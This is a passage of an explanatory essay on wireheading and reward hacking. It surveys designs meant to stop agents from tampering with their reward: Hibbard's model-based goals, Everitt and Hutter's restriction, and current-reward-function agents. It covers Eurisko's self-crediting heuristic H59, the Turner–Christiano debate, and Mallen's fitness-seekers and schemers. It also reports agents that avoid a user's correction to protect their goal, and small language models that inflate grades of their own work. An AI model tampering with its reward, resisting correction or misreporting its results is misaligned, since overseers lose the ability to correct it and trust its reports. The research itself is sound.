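The post illustrates the idea with a drone that can take someone a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the person is equally likely to want it at either place, and that a delivery to the right place is worth 1. The drone always reaches the home but reaches the workplace only half the time. If it flies to the home without asking, the expected value is 0.5. If it asks by message, gets an honest answer and goes where the person wants, the expected value is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75.

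Now suppose the rule for P(U | h) treats any message in the drone's inbox as proof of what the person wants. The drone can write "I'm at home" to itself and fly there, a plan it values at 1. Under a better rule, which ignores messages from the drone itself, the forgery would have a value of only 0.5 and the drone would ask the person. So having the agent learn the utility function doesn't necessarily make the designer's job easier, because the designer now has to write an evidence rule that the agent cannot exploit.

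A rule that correctly identifies what people want may not be enough either. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They give the example of a drug that makes people care only about having more of it. An agent might hand out the drug because the new preferences are so easy to satisfy.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard tried to make an agent's goal refer to the world behind its observations. The agent does this in stages:

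1. It records its history h of actions and observations.
2. It looks for the single program q that best explains the history, by maximising P(h | q) · ρ(q). The prior ρ(q) favours short programs, as in AIXI.
3. It searches that program for something that matches a description its designers wrote in advance, such as "John Smith is healthy".
4. It scores the history by what the program implies about that thing.

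The program may leave the agent unsure of what has happened in the world. If z is one possible history of the program's internal states, the score is an average over all of them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a separate training function that rewards learning. After that it switches to the designers' function, though in a changing world it may have to alternate between the two.

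Hibbard worked through two small examples, each with its own version of the delusion box. In one, a variable in the world is either true or false, and it keeps its value for four steps before taking a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time its previous guess matches the variable. The agent can watch the variable or write its own observations.

An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, an average of 0.875, while one that writes its own observations loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent therefore keeps watching. Forging an observation gains it nothing, because the utility function scores the variable in the model and the forgery does not change that variable.

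Hibbard's agent can learn that there is a variable behind what it sees by writing a false observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something outside the observation must have stored it. Cohen's agent runs a similar test when it holds a piece of paper in front of its camera, and it learns that it can raise its reward by changing what the camera sees. Hibbard's agent learns instead that falsifying its observations does not change the world. Both agents are right about how their sensors work, but they behave differently because their goals refer to different parts of their models.

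Hibbard acknowledged that the two examples are not a general proof. Both worlds contain some randomness, so the agents have to keep observing them. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by ignoring its sensors. Hibbard also acknowledged that the designers' description might match nothing in the model that the agent learns.

It might also match the wrong thing. If air pressure and barometer readings agree throughout training, a description of air pressure could be matched to the readings. The agent would then have the problem of the display and the camera, which it was built to avoid.

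### If the model is wrong

An agent like Hibbard's knows the world only through its inputs and the model it has learned from them. The main objection to all these designs is that an agent could corrupt the model instead of the reward.

Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with two parts, one that tries to form accurate beliefs and one that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first part. They admit that it isn't very realistic to treat the parts of an agent as agents with their own goals, but they think it is hard to stop such parts from working against each other.

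Current-goal evaluation can keep an agent from corrupting its own model if the agent considers the corruption beforehand. Suppose it considers editing its model so that John Smith always appears healthy. If it scores this plan with its current model, it predicts that he will be sick while it believes he is healthy, so it gives the plan a low score. This requires the model to be accurate when the agent chooses. If the model already represents John Smith as healthy whenever a hospital record lists him as healthy, the agent sees nothing wrong with editing the record.

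In the 2013 note, Hibbard replied that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while drying their hair. This is reasonable for an agent whose model is poor throughout, but less convincing for one whose model is excellent except for the one thing its goal refers to. That agent would handle pistols safely and seem competent.

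### A limit on which actions are allowed

Hibbard's approach requires designers to describe what they want in terms the agent can match to its model. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is difficult when the goal is as vague as making people happy, or when the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret. They wanted to keep the convenience of rewards, which let a person guide an agent just by showing how satisfied they are. Their design, value reinforcement learning, treats the reward as evidence about the true utility function and forbids some actions.

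They had already shown that the evidence idea fails without the restriction, since it produces the chess player that loses on purpose. The restriction compares two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent's sensor will report reward r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that r is the correct reward for state s, given the agent's uncertainty about the true utility function.

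The agent may take an action only if B and C agree about every reward in every state to which the action might lead.

If the chess player loses without tampering with its sensor, it expects the sensor to report −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. These probabilities match its beliefs about the correct reward, so the rule allows this plan. If it loses and also fixes the sensor at +1, it expects a report of +1 with certainty but still believes there is only a 1/3 probability that +1 is correct. The rule forbids this plan because the two sets of beliefs disagree.

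The agent then compares the plans that remain. It prefers a neutral position to an honest loss, so it no longer tries to lose.

Everitt and Hutter explain the rule by comparison with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not tell you whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. An agent that fixes its sensor is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. They prove that under the restriction, an action's value reduces to

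V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward r no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, as with an agent that has a fixed utility function, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually receives. Its designers don't need to list the ways it could tamper, or inspect its internal state to find out whether it has altered a sensor.

The rule does not catch every kind of tampering. Suppose the agent thinks +1 and −1 are equally likely to be correct, and rewires its sensor to swap them. It still expects each report half the time, so the rule allows the swap, though the agent has no incentive to make it.

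The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists, and that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter left open how to give an agent initial beliefs about utility functions that reliably meet this condition. They also assume that a sensor misreports only if the agent deliberately alters it, so the agent could learn the wrong goal from a sensor that broke by accident. The agent must also predict correctly what its sensor will do. If it does not realise that an action will disturb the sensor, comparing B and C will not reveal the problem.

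### Rocks, diamonds and the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues study a more direct way of putting current-goal evaluation into a reinforcement learner. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, imagined programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function it has at step k, even if the function will change along the way. If Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force then, the difference is:

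- Plain reward maximiser: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Current-function agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the rocks-and-diamonds world starts with a mistaken reward function that gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond, and there are two rocks and one diamond. A plain maximiser can change the diamond reward to +1 and deliver everything, for a reward of 3 at each step. The current-function agent scores this plan with the function it started with, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Delivering only the rocks scores 2, so it does that and leaves the diamond reward at −1.

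Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to check whether an agent could have an incentive to influence something as a means to higher reward. In these diagrams, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for things the agent tries to maximise, and circles for anything else. Arrows show what affects what. The agent can have the incentive only if the thing it would influence lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to something it maximises. Such a path makes the incentive possible but not certain.

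One way a plain maximiser's action can affect its next reward is by changing the next reward function. A current-function agent's action can't affect its score this way, because the agent scores the future with the reward function it had before it acted.

The next reward function may still affect the agent's score indirectly, by guiding its next action and so changing a later state that the present function will score. An agent that takes this into account wants to keep its reward function as it is. Omohundro had predicted this, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses it formally. This is unwelcome in the grid world, where the agent avoids the user who would have corrected its goal.

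Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version that plans as though it will make all its future choices with its present function. Since it ignores how a correction would change its behaviour, it has no reason to seek or avoid one.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
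| Current-function agent that foresees changes in its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Current-function agent that ignores such changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |
| Agent that treats the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is refusing to wirehead in much the way Yudkowsky described, but the reward function it protects is mistaken. Designing the agent to ignore future changes to its reward function solves this problem, but also makes the agent less likely to protect that function from accidents.

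The last agent in the table tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot alter, and learns what that function is from what the user tells it. It seeks correction, but its designers must specify how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. It might also interrogate the user by force to get information. In another design, the agent works out which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there.

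The guarantee for the current-function agents requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and to score states of the world, not other reward functions. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues expect that these conditions will often not hold completely. For example, if others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as Shulman's agent adopts a taste for revenge.

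### Fake diamonds

Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't protect its inputs. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, an agent can predict an image full of fake diamonds, and its current function will give that image a high score.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. In one, the function scores the whole history of actions and observations, so it can reward the agent only for following a particular successful sequence of moves. In their example, the agent must go up one square, then right one square, and stop. This works, but a designer who knew the right moves could simply program them.

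The other remedy, a new form of Hibbard's idea, is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image. An agent that has stuck a picture of a diamond to its lens can then remember doing so and still believe that the goal area is empty.

For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to earn reward by adopting them. The target of the corrupted-model objection has shifted again, from the agent's model of the world to the reward function that interprets it.

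The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the job. In the grid world they do, because the camera starts out clean and the agent can clear away the fakes. Much depends on whether the agent and its reward function use the same camera. If they do, covering the lens with fake diamonds blinds the agent as well, which gives it some reason to refrain. If they use separate cameras, the agent can put fakes in front of the reward function's camera and still see where it is going.

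### A trial with learning agents

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that these principles had yet to be turned into practical, scalable algorithms. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) say that no earlier work had evaluated the idea in practice. They tested a version of it in neural networks that learn from reward.

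Their agent treats each new experience as something that might change its values for the worse. When the reward it receives differs enough from what it expected, it makes two temporary copies of itself and trains them for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. The agent predicts how each copy would behave and scores both using its current estimate of what is valuable. It learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

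The experiments used four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited these loopholes. In all seven settings, the agents that checked their experiences did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

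The agent has to check a change early, while it still has the goals it would use to judge that change. In one variant, the agent compared itself before and after each training step, and this did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time its behaviour changed, its estimates of value had already shifted in favour of the new behaviour.

The check also requires the agent to have good values to begin with. The agents first learned from data that contained no hacking. In one grid world, 300 training steps on such data were enough to prevent hacking in every run, but without any, the agent hacked like any other. The check also wouldn't have helped with the boat that circled for points if the agent had already learned to value the points. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can reduce its true performance by at most 2ε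 compared with ignoring it. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses might still add up.

A simpler method, which dropped the check and froze the agent's initial model of the reward, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted score rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

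The corrupted-model objection applied in a world where an agent waters tomatoes and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The check prevented hacking there only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are standing, but their agent did not work out the real state of the tomatoes for itself.

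These tests were small, and the check made training the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Opryshko and colleagues showed in only one setting, a grid world where the agent moves a box up and down, that an agent could use a model it had learned itself. In the other tasks, they supplied the model that predicted the results of each copy's actions.

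## Whether errors that favour the indicator are more common than others

An agent that judges plans by its present goals protects whatever goals it has, which could include raising its own reward number. So it matters how often systems acquire that goal. A weather AI could go wrong in many ways, and most of them, such as building an iron shell to keep out cosmic rays, have nothing to do with its reward counter. Still, several arguments suggest that errors that favour the indicator are more common than one would expect by chance. The oldest evidence is a bug in a program from the early 1980s.

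### Eurisko

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) described a program that discovered new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and used them to make further discoveries. Lenat applied it to designing fleets for a war game, laying out computer chips and studying heuristics themselves.

Eurisko stored each concept and heuristic as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number for how valuable the item was. In the war game, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the energy gun's Worth began at 500 and eventually fell to 100, while that of better weapons rose towards the maximum of 1,000. Another slot named the item's creator. At first this was always Lenat, but as Eurisko worked, more and more of these slots named the heuristic that had produced the item.

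One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. They watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising new conjecture appeared. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, being listed as a creator caused a heuristic to be used more often.

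This is the self-crediting error in Yudkowsky's glossary. Worth was supposed to measure how much a heuristic contributed, but H59 happened to raise its own Worth without contributing anything. H59 was a short piece of code, with no desire for a high rating or for anything else.

Eurisko dealt much better with an ordinary bad heuristic. The heuristic H12 had often worked well, so the program generalised it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version passed the quick test for possible relevance much more often, but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions. Eurisko could detect this error from its records, but H59 was putting false entries in those records.

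Lenat also described a heuristic for deleting all heuristics written by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat called this lucky, since the program might have deleted plenty of good heuristics first. Still, a rule that calls for deleting rules like itself is unlikely to last long, whereas H59 became more secure the longer it ran.

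The group found it hard to stop heuristics from gaming the ratings, because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard. The group settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Yudkowsky expected this remedy to work only in the early stages of an AI.

Lenat chose these two cases because they were strange, and he didn't count how many heuristics went wrong in other ways. The group examined H59 because its Worth was 999, and a faulty heuristic with a Worth of 300 would probably have attracted less attention. Ordinary errors were common. When Eurisko edited its own code, most of its generalisations were useless and most of its specialisations were, in Lenat's words, "downright bugs".

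### How selection multiplies a rare error

H59 suggests how a kind of error could be rare among new errors but common among those that last. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program like Eurisko writes 1,000 faulty heuristics, ten of which inflate their own worth. If the program keeps the 50 with the highest worth, all ten should be among them, and their share of the errors would rise from 1% to 20%.

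| How the program chooses 50 of the 1,000 | Inflators kept | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 on average | 1% |
| By worth | 10 | 20% |
| By worth, after an outside check removes nine inflators | 1 | 2% |

In general, if a share p of the heuristics inflate their own worth and the program keeps a share k, inflators can make up as much as p/k of those it keeps. Keeping only 20 heuristics would raise their share to 50%. Less strict selection has a similar effect when repeated. If each round keeps the better half and copies it to restore the original number, the inflators' share doubles each time, rising from 1% to 64% after six rounds.

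A more realistic pool would include some sound heuristics, which would take many of the places not held by inflators. Inflators would then make up an even larger share of the surviving errors.

The argument requires a score that candidates can influence, at least a few candidates that influence it by accident, and no independent check on the results. Eurisko met all three conditions until Lenat's group intervened. A neural network in training meets some of them. Training strengthens whatever scores well, but the network usually cannot write to its own score. It may still influence the score indirectly, for example by producing answers that look better to a grader than they are.

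This kind of selection favours anything that raises the score, whether or not the system values the score. A network that has learned to flatter its grader benefits in the same way as H59. So the arithmetic is better evidence that systems will end up with inflated indicators than that they will have the indicator as a final goal.

### Correlation

A more direct argument about final goals is that nothing else is sure to match the rewards a learning system receives as closely as reward itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is "100% correlated with reward itself". If the weather AI earns reward 1,000 times, and 30 of those times the barometers were faulty and the pressure hadn't risen, then "raise the reward" accounts for all 1,000 rewards, while "raise the pressure" accounts for 970.

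Many wrong goals about the world can also match the reward perfectly, at least for a while. The agent that ran right instead of collecting the coin lost no reward for doing so in training. Its designers could correct this by putting the coin in other places, so that running right no longer earned the reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains why this remedy might fail with a model that pursues its grader's approval. Wherever the designers move the coin, such a model works out that the grader now rewards reaching it, and goes there. It earns as much reward as a model with the intended goal, so training cannot penalise it. If that is right, each round of corrections removes some wrong goals about the world but leaves the goal of pleasing the grader. Even if that goal was no more common than others at first, it might be common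 among the errors that remain after developers test and retrain a model. This seems a better argument than the correlation alone, because it also explains why other errors would become rarer.

It does depend on the model's being right about its grader. A model that guesses wrongly loses reward, and training can then change it.

### Generality and cost

Almost any system that learns or tracks its progress has some indicator of success. A chess program, a cleaning robot and a weather AI could acquire different wrong goals about their tasks, but all three could make the error of valuing the reward number.

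Valuing reward can be the most common single error and still account for a small share of all errors. Suppose there are 100 systems, each with 50 possible errors that are specific to its task and one error, valuing its reward, that is possible in all of them. If every error has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect one case of a system valuing its reward and only 0.01 cases of any particular task-specific error. But we should expect 50 task-specific errors in total, so valuing reward would account for only about 2% of all errors.

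Generality might also raise the probability of the error within a single system. Højmark and colleagues call tracking the grader's preferences a general strategy that scores well across many environments. A language model that trains on mazes, sonnets and bug fixes uses its knowledge of mazes in only some of its tasks, but could use a habit of working out what the grader will score highly in all of them. Training would then strengthen that habit more often than the knowledge of mazes. Turner, who doubts that reward usually becomes the goal, accepts that a broad curriculum could have this effect, but adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded tasks.

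Indicators are also easy to control because, as Armstrong noted, they are much smaller than what they measure. Raising air pressure by 1% across the planet would take roughly 50 trillion tonnes of extra gas, while putting domes around the barometers would take only some building materials and pumps. An agent could also often interfere at more than one point, by tampering with the reward function, its inputs or its output.

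When tampering is easy, an agent is more likely to discover it by accident and to benefit from it if it does. But ease of tampering doesn't make a system value the indicator, and small things are often easy to protect. Designers can put a reward counter on a separate computer, which they can't do with the atmosphere.

### Human selfishness as a bad guide

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that human goals centre on the individual because evolution selected individuals for surviving and having offspring, not because of any "inherent recursivity" in having goals. On this view, people's self-centred goals are no reason to think that any mind with goals comes to favour itself.

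Yudkowsky also pointed out that if goal systems naturally favoured themselves, a person's goal system should value itself. Instead it values the whole person, who is the unit that reproduces. An AI that has not gone through this kind of selection would have no reason to be selfish. In Yudkowsky's view, a self-centred goal system has to be added to a mind.

This is a good answer to the claim that self-reference alone produces self-interest, but it does not refute the selection argument. If selection made people favour the unit it acted on, it could do the same in other systems. Eurisko selected individual heuristics and ended up with one that favoured itself.

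Yudkowsky's discussion of evolved AI also suggests a limit on what selection can do. He imagined breeding AIs by random mutation and keeping those that play chess best. Whatever final goals the AIs began with, they would end up with the goal of winning at chess, because nothing else would affect which ones reproduced. They would acquire an instinct for protecting pawns but none for protecting their own memory, since the games never threaten it. By the same reasoning, if none of the AIs can reach the scoring equipment during the tournament, the tournament doesn't favour those that want to reach it.

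### Turner's case against

Alex Turner gives the most thorough argument that training will not usually make reward the goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward.

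In one of the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, taking action a in situation s changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the network's probability of taking that action in that situation, G is the reward that followed, and α controls the size of the change. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and G determines how far to move them. The formula doesn't require the network to represent G, or even to receive it as an input.

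Turner therefore thinks that "reward" is a misleading word and suggests "cognition-updater". Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot was presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself, but the considerations that guide its choices are about rubbish. Pressing the button would only train it to press the button more, and nothing in its past has given it a reason to want that.

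Training would strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot had them from the start, but Turner doesn't think this possibility is a reason to expect the robot to end up valuing reward. If the robot works in a blue room, it could equally have been thinking about the blue walls, and few people expect it to end up valuing those.

The formula also adjusts the network only in response to actions the network has taken. If the chance of tampering in any one training episode is one in a billion, a million episodes give only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it ever happens. If the chance is one in 10,000, we should expect tampering about 100 times in those million episodes, and more if each success makes the next more likely. Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour rely on far more thorough exploration than is possible in the real world, where an AI that tried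 every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner also argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people do not spend their lives trying to make as many copies of their genes as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting red objects. This is a direct reply to the correlation argument, because matching the reward perfectly gives the indicator no advantage over anything else that matches it perfectly.

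Once an agent has some other goal, it may also avoid the button to protect that goal, as Yudkowsky's AI would. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

Turner's conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to place some secondary value on reward, and thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do, because an early accidental press could start a habit.

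Turner's argument explains why tampering that never happens is never reinforced, but in Eurisko tampering did happen. The program constantly altered its heuristics, all of which could write to its records, and one of them, H59, soon did so in a way that was rewarded.

### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for the reward they should bring than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. Training would favour neither approach only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

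Lukas Finnveden explained why this might not require any tampering during training. Reward and task completion differ slightly throughout ordinary work. If they differed only when the AI seized the button, an AI that never tried to seize it could keep its original goal. Suppose a person rating an AI's answers prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one in 5% of cases. In those cases, an AI that aims at the person's approval gets more reward than one that aims at correct answers. It can keep finding these small gains without ever discovering where its reward comes from.

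Byrnes took a position between the two. If reward and task completion go together in an agent's early experience, the agent might come to want either or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. An agent that already wants to complete its task might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Training also does not always select the network that earns slightly more reward, because training methods often include a penalty or other feature that favours one kind of network over another. Turner claimed that agents will not try to maximise reward, but Byrnes would have said only that they will not necessarily do so.

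Christiano was also unconvinced by the comparison with people. Human brains do a lot besides learning from reward, and people don't seem to learn the fear of death that way, for example. If so, the fact that most people are not reward optimisers is weak evidence about a system whose behaviour comes mainly from reward training.

The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do treat reward as the target, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Jacob Cannell similarly argued that if an agent that plans with a model of the world can predict how a reward would change its future behaviour, it can presumably also predict the reward, and he would expect the agent to pursue it. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which plans in order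 to obtain reward, is an extreme example. Turner's argument has little force against an agent that plans by adding up predicted rewards and picking the largest total.

The robot in Turner's example also starts out knowing nothing about reward. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before anyone rewards it, so reward training may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner mentioned this case in 2022 but had not analysed it. Turner has since accepted that it weakens part of the argument, but still predicts that reward training won't by itself produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal. A commenter under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would bet that a planner built from GPT-3, an early large language model, would rate highly a plan to type a command that makes it feel amazingly good.

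*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, how often a model wireheads would depend partly on the correlation between reward and behaviour, and partly on how closely the assistant resembles characters in that text who care about their scores.

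### Which motivations training selects

In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research tries to separate what selection can explain from what it cannot. Mallen treats a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, or pieces of its processing that influence what it does. For each pattern, Mallen asks whether the actions it causes in training make it more likely to have influence once the system is in use. A pattern whose actions strongly promote its own selection is more likely to be present at the end of training.

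Three kinds of motivation do well by this standard.

| Motivation | What the system wants | Why training keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or something close to it such as being selected | It pursues what training selects for |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal that requires power | It seeks reward in order to reach deployment |
| Kludge | A patchwork of narrower things, such as passing particular tests and flattering users | Each one happens to score well where it applies |

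If all three are well adapted to training, they behave the same way there and exploit the same loopholes, so selection for behaviour cannot favour one over another. Which one appears depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, such as a tendency of training to find simple patterns or ones that apply in many situations. Mallen's model supports part of Turner's reply to the selection argument, because in the model a system can be excellent at getting reward without wanting it.

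Mallen thinks the priors may favour fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker needs one goal for all situations, while a kludge needs many. A schemer has to keep reasoning that reward will serve its long-term goal, and if that extra step never makes a difference in training, it may disappear and leave an agent that just wants the reward. But Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Developers can, for instance, tell a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable, so that it can score well without learning to work against their instructions.

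Mallen also doubts that reward is special among the things a fitness-seeker might want. It might want a high total reward for the whole episode, or a high return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow that action, with later ones discounted. If training gives a single reward at the end and does not discount it, the two are equal, and observers cannot tell from the system's behaviour which it wants. It might also want to be the system that developers deploy, even if that means getting less reward. Anyone counting errors that favour the indicator has to decide how many of these motives to include.

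In this scheme, the system most like H59 is one that wants to be selected, which Mallen calls an influence-seeker, though H59 had no goals. Some training methods might favour an influence-seeker over a plain reward-seeker. These methods limit how much each step can change an action's probability, often to about 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher reward brings no further reinforcement. A pattern that gave up other things for enormous rewards would then lose out to one that aimed directly at being reinforced.

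*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, which Anders wrote with Mallen's help, compares systems that want reward only for the current episode with systems that want it beyond the episode. Anders thinks the first kind is more likely, because reinforcement learning favours it. The second kind might be more natural before reinforcement learning begins and could survive if the pressure against it is weak. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen writes that the misalignment of current AIs is still somewhat incoherent but "increasingly resembles" fitness-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found a trend in that direction in one model during training.

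These are judgements about plausibility, and Mallen acknowledges a large gap in the model behind them. The model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations, and Mallen says this reflection might turn out to be the main cause of those motivations.

### What to count

None of these researchers has counted how often different wrong goals occur. A count would first need a rule for grouping them, because the indicator could be the most common single error and still account for only 2% of the total, as in the example of 100 systems. It would also need to include wrong goals that rarely come up in discussions of wireheading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that the rewards people specify often mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. A weather AI rewarded for running pumps might come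 to value running them for its own sake, and that wrong goal would concern the world rather than the barometers.

The selection argument could be tested by comparing errors when they first arise with errors that survive. Someone could record every heuristic that Eurisko writes, note which ones raise their own Worth, and check whether these make up a larger share of the highly rated faulty heuristics than of all faulty heuristics. This may be feasible, since Eurisko's source code was found in a public archive in 2023 and was running again the following year. Repeating the test with and without the protected layer would show how much of the effect depends on access to the ratings.

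Neural networks are harder to classify, because the same behaviour can come from different goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. Counting cases of cheating would therefore overstate how many models care about the indicator. It would also miss models that care about it but behave well because they expect good behaviour to be rewarded.

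Researchers could extend the coin example by training 200 agents in a world where four things always go together: reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand edge, touching something red and seeing a score rise on a display. They would then separate the four and see which one each agent pursued. If all four were equally easy to notice and learn, and every agent pursued one of them, about 50 agents should pursue the score. If 70 or more did, that would be strong evidence of a bias towards it. The difficult part would be making the four equally easy to learn, since an agent might prefer the score only because a number on a screen is easier to detect than a coin.

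The same experiment could test the explanations separately. If generality matters, agents trained on many different games with the same score display should pursue the score more often than agents trained on one. If exploration matters, letting some agents alter the display during training should greatly change how often they pursue the score. The designers could also retrain every agent that pursued the edge or the colour, then count again to see whether this correction raises the proportion of agents that pursue the score.

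## What experiments and incidents show

Most experiments on wireheading test whether a system will exploit its indicator when it can. Testing whether the system values the indicator is harder, because a trained habit can produce the same behaviour. Everitt and Hutter's simulated agent provides no evidence on this question, since its programmers gave it the goal of maximising reward. In more recent experiments, researchers train a system and then examine what it has learned.

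### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, choose their own reward, which is the simplest way to wirehead. They trained the models on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries by how closely the wording matched a reference summary.

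| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Self-grading | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grading conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade affected the reward. If grades rose further above accuracy in the self-grading condition, that effect must have caused the difference.

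After 500 rounds of training, the self-grading Llama model earned a reward of about 0.95 for its summaries, but their accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned no reward. More than half of the inflation in the self-grading condition was therefore ordinary overconfidence. If accuracy in the honest condition was near the control's 0.20, those models gave themselves an average grade of about 0.75.

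Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks because honest work offers a less certain reward. A simpler reason may be that grades are capped at 1, so a model that is right 80% of the time cannot inflate its grade by more than 0.20.

They also prove that wireheading is the best policy when manipulation is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most some lower amount r. Each step of honest work then loses at least 1 − r in reward, which is 0.80 if r is 0.20.

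Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This may be because the model could already do single-digit sums and training did little to discourage correct answers. Africa and Ting think that capable models might treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together, but that explanation seems less likely here because correct answers earned no reward in this condition.

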